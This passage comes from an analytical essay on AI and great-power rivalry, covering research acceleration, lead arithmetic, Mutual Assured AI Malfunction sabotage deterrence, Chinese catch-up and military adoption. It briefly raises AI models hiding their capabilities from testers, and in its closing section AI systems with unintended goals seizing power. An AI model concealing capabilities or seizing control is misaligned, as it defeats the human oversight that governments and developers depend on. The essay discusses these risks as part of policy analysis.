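
labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, 1.3 times as much labour gives about 1.15 times as much progress (1.3^0.55). On these assumptions, agents that complete almost half the tasks in a large part of the job would speed up research by about 15%.

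This sum leaves out the time people spend checking work and repairing failures, which would make the gain smaller, and experiments that nobody would have had time to try without agents, which would make it larger. Bottlenecks can also be stricter than Tadepalli's model allows. In the extreme case, described in a discussion of an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, half of researchers' time goes to work other than coding, and code is useless without that work. Even instant coding could then do no more than double output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In its September report, OpenAI likewise expected overall progress to lag behind its figures on code and experiments, and stressed that people still set research priorities.

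Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but Tadepalli points to the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this computing power when they become more productive, and counting that increase brings AI's share below half.

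For relations between states, this dispute is about what a lead consists of. If AI drives most of the acceleration, the lead lies mainly in having the best model, and anyone who stole that model could gain much of the lead at once. If computing power matters as much, the thief would also need chips to run the model and its experiments. This computing is expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for some researchers' coding agents. Delaney notes that a shortage of computing power might stop China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

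### What happens to a six-month lead

The numbers in this illustration are invented. One country's laboratories start six months ahead of another's. An "ordinary month" is the progress researchers made in a month before AI helped them. With strong feedback, a laboratory makes one ordinary month of progress per month for the first six months, then two, four and eight per month over the next three half-years. The follower begins the same sequence six months later, except where noted in the table.

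| Assumption | Leader's pace at the end of two years | Gap in ordinary months | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1 | 6 | 6 months |
| Both get feedback, but it stops at double the old pace | 2 | 12 | 6 months |
| Both get strong feedback | 8 | 48 | 6 months |
| Both get strong feedback, and the follower copies every advance after three months | 8 | 24 | 3 months |
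| Only the leader gets strong feedback | 8 | 72 | 6 years |

If both sides get the same feedback and neither interferes, the follower stays exactly six months behind, because it passes through the same stages on the same schedule. But the capability gap grows, because with strong feedback those six months contain four years of ordinary progress. The dominance doctrine's claim that a gap can only grow is therefore right about capability but not necessarily about time. The follower falls further behind in time only if it lacks something the leader has, such as enough chips, or if the leader holds it back.

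METR's estimate is close to the case where the pace doubles once. A six-month lead would then be worth a year of ordinary progress, which is useful but far short of the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War example. The estimate is also for AI research, and weapons development might speed up much less. The dominance view holds only if the pace keeps rising well beyond anything METR measured.

The same arithmetic is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He wants democracies to have a "healthy lead" so that they can slow down at a dangerous moment, perhaps by six months, to make their AI safe. That delay would use up a six-month lead but leave 18 months of a two-year lead, which is why he thinks the difference between a lead of two years and one of two months could matter so much.

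### Who might hold the lead

In most versions of the argument, the United States leads. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* links to the *AI 2027* team's prediction that the United States will stay ahead of China in the near future. Aschenbrenner also expected Western laboratories to have the better methods, an advantage that might equal having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

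But he thought China could overcome this by building more and stealing the methods. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he believed its less advanced chips would be good enough, though more expensive. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that theft would be easy. Writing in 2026, Lifland and colleagues similarly think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may get the model itself.

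Aschenbrenner would prefer a US-led coalition of democracies to hold the lead. Once its victory was clear, the coalition would offer China and others a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference if they accepted limits on the technology. He cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent, but it fits badly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty came out of a world with two superpowers. Five states already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and Moscow helped negotiate it.

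China would also have to believe the promise. Patell and Guest explain why a state approaching a decisive advantage would struggle to make such a promise credible. Consequences that restrain Washington today, such as damage to its reputation, might seem trivial to a government that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Its leaders could also change, or their aims could change as dominance came within reach. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier if rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect it to be temporary.

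A company could take the lead first, since companies build the most advanced American systems. Anthropic once told prospective investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. But a company would need a government's armed forces, or a substitute for them, to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest expect that the US government might buy the most important capabilities or become more closely involved with the companies. Rival countries may assume that the companies and the government are closely connected even if they aren't. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A private laboratory's breakthrough could therefore make the Chinese government fear American dominance before the US government had any access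 to the technology.

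## The view that rivals will deter any bid for dominance by sabotage

A government that feared a rival's lead in AI might try to sabotage the rival's project before knowing whether the lead was permanent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on that possibility. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

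They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could get everyone killed. Its rivals would be in mortal danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have little reason to start. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three give the example that if Beijing were close to a superintelligence that could improve itself, Washington might threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres.

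MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, which has confused the debate. The forecast is that rivals can already spy on and damage the largest AI projects, so mutual deterrence exists by default, without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default. The recommendation is that governments keep their projects exposed to sabotage and make the resulting standoff safer.

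The threat comes in stages. Intelligence agencies watch the rival's data centres, chip supplies and scientists. If they find a dangerous project, their government can degrade it covertly. The next steps are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

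Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prepare this escalation ladder. Each should tell the others which projects it would attack and how far it would go, and should develop limited means of sabotage so that it doesn't have to start with a missile strike. They also want companies to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and governments to avoid hardening these sites too much, because a project nobody could damage would look like a bid for dominance. Inspections could eventually distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

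### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the threat | The attacker's whole society | The rival's AI project, with other targets held in reserve |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival achieves dominance |
| Trigger | A missile launch, which sensors can usually detect | Gradual progress, mostly inside companies |
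| How the threat works | It punishes | It mainly prevents, though wider attacks would punish |
| What has to survive | Each side's retaliatory forces | Each side's ability to damage the other's AI |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear trigger, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that some of these features don't matter. They argue that MAIM doesn't need forces that can retaliate after an attack, because it is a form of preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that a saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, since a ruined training run sets a project back whoever ruined it.

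That resolves the objection about attribution but supports a more serious one. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that peace under MAD depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. MAIM depends on both sides being able to gain from one. Its targets are data centres instead of missile silos, which makes a first strike less terrible but easier to order. MAIM could therefore produce stability only if states gave up their bids for dominance before anyone had to carry out the threat of sabotage.

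### When sabotage pays

A simple rule shows when the threat would be credible. Let q be the chance that a project will bring the rival dominance if nobody interferes, s the chance that sabotage works, D the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage pays when

q × s × D > C.

With invented values of 0.2 for q, 0.5 for s, 1,000 for D and 60 for C, the expected gain from sabotage is 100. This exceeds C, so the state does better to sabotage. If sabotage works only one time in five (s = 0.2), the expected gain falls to 40 and the state does better to hold back. It breaks even when s is 0.3.

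Most of C, the expected cost of sabotage, may come from the risk of war. Suppose that sabotage costs 10 units for certain and brings a 10% chance of a war that would cost 500. C is then 60. If the rival can raise the perceived chance of war to 25%, C rises to 135, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile, even with a 50% chance of success. If the war might go nuclear and cost as much as domination (1,000 units), a 10% chance of war raises C to 110.

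The rule doesn't determine whether the leader would stop. Suppose the leader gains 500 if its project succeeds and loses a 50-unit investment if sabotage works. With s at 0.5, continuing is worth 225 on average (0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 50), compared with zero for stopping. Even with s at 0.9, continuing is worth 5. A sincere threat could therefore fail to deter the leader, and the rival would then attack.

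In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the same point without the arithmetic. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, stopping voluntarily would impose "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses its programme either way. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a state would have to threaten wider punishment to deter a determined rival. It also notes that leaders tend to dislike risk, so they might give up a project with a positive expected value if it could end in disaster.

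Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money on protection, and it may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. They also doubt that any state would continue whatever the consequences once its rivals had begun to escalate. The first part of this reply is persuasive, but it supports only the weaker claim that MAIM would slow rivals down, rather than deter them.

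### Seeing the danger in time

A saboteur has to estimate q from outside. If q is 0.05 but leaders believe it is 0.2, they will spend 60 units on an attack worth 25. If they underestimate q instead, they may do nothing while a rival becomes dominant.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that both mistakes are likely. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which has published his critics as well as his reply. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms can make those counts misleading. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Counting can also cause false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might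 mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Spies who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal it too.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think there would be time to notice an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human involvement. This is the event they most want states to deter, and they say most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. AI Frontiers is less confident, since a sudden breakthrough could shorten that period to days.

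Evidence from 2026 supports the critics' doubts about how much outsiders can see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the evidence is inside the companies. Some companies have since published such evidence voluntarily, but they could stop when rivals most needed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but is supposed to get them by making that threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening unrelated targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be closer to blackmail than deterrence, and the rival would have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary espionage could support a rough version of MAIM until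 states agreed on something better.

### Where the line is

Even a state with perfect information would have to decide what justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect "salami slicing", in which the leader takes steps that are each too small to provoke a response, until it has crossed any line its rivals might have drawn. Using the intelligence recursion as the threshold is meant to solve this problem, because fully automated research sounds like a definite event.

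Anthropic's published figures suggest that a red line at fully autonomous research may not give rivals a clear point at which to act. The share of research that Claude led rose steeply between February and August 2026, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous, so by the strict definition the company was no closer to the line. A rival government that waited for full autonomy might see the share climb to 60% or 90% without having a reason to act in any particular month. MIRI objects that the line also comes too late, since a state could move quickly from permissible automation to a decisive weapon.

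Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold, although they agree that one as vague as "AGI" would be useless. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it. A state can also make its limits clearer by starting with small acts of sabotage.

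In these examples the response is uncertain, but everyone would know that the grid had failed or that a jet had crossed a border. With AI, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened, so the leader could honestly regard the first act of sabotage as unprovoked.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could check those more easily, and there would be time to respond after a violation. But this would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to keep. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made a similar proposal for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

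### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja think states can disrupt frontier AI. The leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers couldn't easily put them underground. Security is lax at most laboratories, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that powerful states could block it for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs for the race.

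The critics think an attack would usually cause only a delay. According to MIRI, developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI also reports that in the tabletop exercises its analyst had seen, China and the United States often sabotaged each other but never halted AI development. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

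Delaying a rival has some value, but to measure it the rule has to use the reduction in the rival's chance of dominance. If sabotage cuts that chance from 0.2 to 0.15, the gain is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50, which is less than the loss of 60. The attacker would do better if it used the delay to catch up or negotiate, and worse if the rival rebuilt at a hidden site.

The first real test of how exposed data centres are to attack came in March 2026. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes how Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, while debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all three went offline, and banking and payment services failed. The attack showed that cheap weapons can disable data centres. But Amazon advised its customers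 to move their work to other regions, which is the kind of recovery that MAIM's critics expect. A large training run would be harder to move because it needs thousands of closely connected chips.

RUSI calls Iran's attack on data centres in two Gulf states the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure, and expects more such attacks. The attack weakens Wildeford and Delaney's argument that states regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. It is much weaker evidence about China and the United States, since Iran was already at war and neither Gulf state has nuclear weapons. Iran also probably didn't know whether the buildings were used for military work. A state trying to hit one dangerous AI project could have the same difficulty knowing what a building is used for.

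Sabotage becomes harder as training a given model takes fewer chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 100,000 chips this year would need about 17,000 next year and fewer than 3,000 the year after. The leading projects will probably stay large, because developers use the savings to train better models and because automated research needs chips for experiments. But a limit on the size of data centres would have to tighten every year, and a state that destroyed one large site might face the same capability in several small ones two years later.

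Better AI hacking could make sabotage harder. By April 2026 Anthropic had hired security contractors to check the software flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model was reporting. Such tools help attackers, but they also let defenders find and repair flaws first. The state that wants to sabotage its rival is normally behind, so it would be attacking with weaker tools. Its chance of success would be highest early on, when it had the least evidence that the rival would become dominant. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

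### Whether the threat would start a war

The RAND commentary predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr restates the argument, each side would watch the other's progress with near-paranoia because it could never be sure when the critical moment had come. The leader would also have reason to hurry, because superintelligence would let it block any attack. AI Frontiers describes how this could turn into Schelling's reciprocal fear, with each side tempted to attack the other's AI project first.

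Wildeford and Delaney think fear of war might prevent sabotage altogether. They cite America's threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, which Hendrycks and Khoja also use to defend vague limits. If that threat works, it should also discourage China from a serious attack on American data centres. Declaring data centres critical infrastructure would probably strengthen this deterrent. ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, recommends that status for the whole AI sector.

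Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race. A country such as Russia, with a weak AI industry, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They reject the RAND commentary's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", saying the words better describe a bid for total dominance. Limited attacks that escalate in steps at least give both sides chances to stop.

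Proponents of MAIM are right that the race would be dangerous without it, but a declared policy of sabotage wouldn't necessarily make the race safer. That would depend on whether the leading state believed that stopping would protect it, an assurance that any deterrent threat needs. A state that sabotaged its rival while continuing its own project would give no such assurance. Delaney thinks China could avoid this problem by offering to limit its own development in exchange for an American slowdown.

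In December 2025 he also estimated the probability of each step in the forecast. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. There is also a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgments, and the steps affect one another, but they show how someone who accepts much of MAIM's logic can still expect it to fail.

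### Exposure or resilience

If MAIM already describes relations between the great powers, there should be some sign of it. In 2025 MIRI asked why states weren't threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from using export controls. Early in 2026 Mazarr found that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which adopting AI mattered as much as having the best model. The faster progress reported since then could change their minds. CNAS now wants the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Governments could use that channel to explain their limits before anyone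 tests them.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", reverses MAIM's advice. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and each would disperse, hide and harden its own so that an attack would achieve little. In a RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach that combines a more resilient AI industry with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They base it on the measures that protected nuclear forces during the Cold War.

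Under the decision rule, hardening has two opposite effects on the gain from sabotage. It can reduce s from 0.5 to 0.2, which cuts the gain to 40 and makes an attack unattractive. But if the rival takes the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance and raises its estimate of q from 0.2 to 0.35, the gain rises to 70 and sabotage becomes worthwhile again. Missile silos and submarines caused less of this problem because they protected weapons meant for retaliation, while a hardened data centre protects the project the rival fears. A state that chose resilience would therefore also have to convince its rivals that it wasn't building a decisive weapon inside.

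## The view that rivals will catch up and adoption will be slow

The dominance doctrine and MAIM both assume that a state with a lead in AI could quickly gain power over its rivals. Many political scientists and defence analysts expect a slower shift, for three separate reasons. Knowledge spreads, so rivals can soon build what the leader has built. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology. And battle has physical limits, such as the need for supplies and the enemy's prepared defences, that better planning cannot remove.

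A state seeking dominance would have to overcome all three, but some protect its rivals more than others. If knowledge spreads, rivals get the same tools, whereas slow adoption alone may only delay the leader's dominance.

### How far behind is China?

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the clearest evidence that knowledge spreads. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days these models took to match earlier scores by the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports a similar estimate from Mozilla, which also found the Chinese models much cheaper to use.

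Other comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper.

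Such percentages can understate the leader's advantage. If the leader scores 97 out of 100 and the follower 94, the gap is about 3%, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. Public scores also don't show any lead that a laboratory keeps private. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 93 days brings about as much progress as six months used to. The figures are good evidence against an American lead of several years in released models, but they can't rule out a larger hidden lead.

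How China stays so close also matters. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

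If the official is right, China's position depends on access that American companies could restrict. A government making a bid for dominance would presumably restrict it first, so copying would fail when rivals most needed it. But copying probably doesn't fully explain China's position. In June, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached the top of a global ranking for coding by AI agents, and a model that only imitated others would struggle to pass them.

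Chips are harder to copy, but Chinese laboratories have been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If Moonshot lost this access entirely, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Raschka took his measurement two weeks after the rule began, too soon for the rule to have had much effect.

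Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from December 2026, contains evidence both for and against the view that rivals will catch up. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute. The importance of algorithms should encourage rivals, because employees can take algorithms to another company and spies can steal them. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with fewer chips might keep learning the leader's methods a few months late and never overtake it. So the case for a durable American lead is stronger for research capacity than for the models themselves.

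### Why adoption could matter more than invention

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared an armed force that can't absorb AI to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Other interviewees also thought the decisive factor would be whether armed forces could build AI into their doctrine, operations and decisions. One expert said officers had enough information about AI but didn't yet believe it "viscerally", which is a reason to let them experiment with AI themselves.

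Slow adoption doesn't automatically help the follower, as a simple sum shows:

leader's military head start = rival's lag in AI + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

Suppose the rival is four months behind in AI. If both armed forces need three years to field a new system, the leader keeps its four-month head start. If the rival needs only two years, it fields the system eight months before the leader. If instead the leader needs one year and the rival three, the leader's head start grows to 28 months. When the gap in AI is as small as the one Raschka measured, differences in fielding time could easily matter more than the gap. Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking one part of fielding time, "Compute Mobilization Latency", which is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that power is available.

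*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, explains why putting AGI into military use takes work. Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, classes AGI as a "non-kinetic" technology, like the internet or industrial automation. It moves information and has no physical force of its own, so it has a military effect only when someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure, such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. Engineers then have to test the combination, which is difficult if an advanced model can hide its capabilities.

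This argument is strong for aircraft but weaker for cyberattacks. An attacker can reach a pipeline through a control system that the victim has already built and connected to a network. Dumbacher herself notes that hackers have recently attacked American pipelines and water plants, targets that once required a physical attack. AI could therefore change cyber conflict within weeks of a breakthrough while having little effect on tank warfare for years.

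Price affects adoption too. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that the United States has bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. A slightly worse model that thousands of military units can afford may add more to a country's strength than the best model in a few headquarters.

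### What better planning cannot change

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another Perry World House essay, political scientist Weisiger (2025) assumes that AGI exists and asks how much it would help in a war between capable opponents. AGI could make better and faster decisions. Weisiger thinks both advantages are real but easy to overstate.

Better decisions help less than they might because a competent enemy is unpredictable. If an attacker must choose between two mountain passes and the defender tosses a coin to decide which to guard, the attacker will meet the defender half the time, however intelligent it is. Even brilliant campaigns have involved this kind of risk. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 succeeded partly because it deceived the French and British, who could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had understood the plan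 sooner. Weisiger thinks an AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail.

The attacker at the passes could improve its odds by learning how the coin fell, so surveillance may matter more than strategic skill. Pruet and colleagues describe another way to beat a competent opponent. Some moves in a campaign, such as rerouting supplies, look attractive until their consequences appear several steps later. If one side can plan ten steps ahead and the other only six, a trap that closes on the eighth step will catch only the second. The advantage would appear quite suddenly, once one side could plan far enough ahead.

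Physical obstacles limit the advantage of speed. AI-controlled drone swarms might overwhelm local defences, but in Ukraine each successful innovation has led the other side to invest in countermeasures, from targeted jamming to simple nets. Weapons that give one side an advantage become priority targets, and few would survive for long. Even an army that used AGI well would therefore need constant replacements, so its factories would limit what it could do. Defenders can also use AI, and Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to attack.

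Weisiger draws a different lesson from Iraq than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks the American-led invasion of 2003 showed that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite opponent conventionally, but it doesn't follow that an advanced army without AGI would do as badly. Victory also wouldn't guarantee political control, since the United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't impose the governments it wanted. People who suspected that a message was AI propaganda might resist an occupier even more. He also argues that nuclear weapons would still deter direct threats to a nuclear power's core interests.

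Weisiger's case is weakest on cyber conflict, where he thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. He argues that AGI would have no reliable way into systems disconnected from outside networks. But Stuxnet got into a plant that had no internet connection, probably on a portable drive, and AI has become much better at finding software flaws since he wrote. His argument about supply limits is stronger. Automated factories might eventually remove those limits, but someone would have to build the factories first, which would give rivals time to respond.

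### Whether faster progress would be safer

If power shifts gradually, governments may spend years unsure who is ahead. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. States that can't tell whether a rival's new technology is defensive tend to assume the worst and respond in kind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress, if rivals could see it, would shorten the period of uncertainty.

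Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments understand one another. It might forecast the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on a country's domestic politics, or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread. Rival states could keep their own systems but agree on common tests and formats, so that their leaders started from similar estimates of a move's consequences. She acknowledges that similar estimates would be dangerous if the systems shared a mistake.

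Her argument depends more on whether governments can see AI progress than on how fast it is. She assumes that they can observe signs such as test results and the scale of training while full AGI remains 15 to 30 years away. The forecasts from November 2026 make that timetable look much too long, and the most revealing evidence of acceleration is inside companies. Speed alone can make progress harder for governments to track, because intelligence assessments go out of date sooner.

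In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that racing also encourages developers to neglect safety. He writes that companies once held back models for many months but now often describe external testing lasting days or weeks. Kreps is right that a slow transition could be dangerous, but her remedy would require companies and governments to disclose much more than they do now.

### Preparing for a long contest

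If early leads are temporary, a state has less reason to attack or to gamble on developing advanced AI first, and more reason to make sure it can withstand setbacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, compares the development of advanced AI to a sprint and its use to a marathon. AI will cause accidents and disruption as well as benefits, so Jackson thinks countries should compete on net benefit. He found that neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats managing accidents and disruption as a source of national advantage.

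Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that gets AI later but suffers 5% less damage from it, and eventually overtakes the winner. Invented figures show when that could happen. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and does 90 of damage to the winner, so the winner gains 10. The runner-up suffers 85.5 of damage and gains 14.5. If it starts two years late, it catches up about six and a half years after the winner began. But if the damage to the winner is only 20, the runner-up gains 81 a year to the winner's 80, and catching up takes 162 years. His argument is therefore strongest if AI does almost as much damage as good. It also assumes that the winner doesn't use its head start to keep the runner-up from getting the technology.

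Frelinger and Mueller designed their Rideout strategy for uncertainty about how the AI race will go. They want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep its leaders' long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This has an advantage over strategies that depend on a forecast, because a resilient power grid or a defence against drones is useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050.

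Mazarr bases his version of resilience more directly on gradual change. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with many discoveries taking years to validate or manufacture. He would protect infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, train the public, and prepare services to keep running in a degraded state. He would also have the United States keep investing in AI, since resilience is of limited use to a country that falls far behind.

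### If change comes too fast

If AI can improve itself, rivals might not have enough time to catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, simulated competition between two economies 4,000 times under widely varying assumptions. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the economies tended back towards parity.

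These shares aren't forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. The most important range is for the effect of a technology gap on its own growth, which he varied from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. With no other influences, a gap would halve in about 2.3 years at the bottom of the range and double in about 1.4 years at the top. Values above zero represent AI that improves itself and widens the gap. They make up five-eighths of the range, or about 2,500 runs. Of these, 1,942 (roughly 78%) ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (between 5% and 6%).

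Sytsma also tested what happened if the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then did everything it could to restrict the leader's technology, chips and growth. Without self-improving AI, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. With self-improving AI, it worked in only 12%, rising to about 25% if the follower acted early. Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, so the follower would have plenty of time to see it coming, though it usually couldn't prevent it.

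The simulations cover income, not military power, and they assume that AI works reliably and can fully replace human labour. But they show that the gradual view depends most on any feedback from self-improving AI being too weak to outpace the spread of knowledge. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, since the gap between released American and Chinese models shrank while research inside at least one American company sped up. Sytsma recommends that governments track how fast AI use and hardware investment are growing, and how much each improves the next generation of models, and that they prepare their responses.

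## The view that decisions will pass from people to AI systems

The dominance doctrine, MAIM and the view that rivals will catch up differ on which states will gain power from AI, but all three assume that governments will still decide how to use it. Some researchers doubt this. If AI systems end up making the important decisions in both Washington and Beijing, it will matter much less which country built the better systems.

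People could lose control to AI systems in two ways. Officials could gradually delegate one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take those decisions back. Or AI systems with goals that their makers did not intend could seize power more abruptly, as in RAND's AGI Coup scenario. Insiders who misuse AI to grab power are a different problem, because people would still be in charge.

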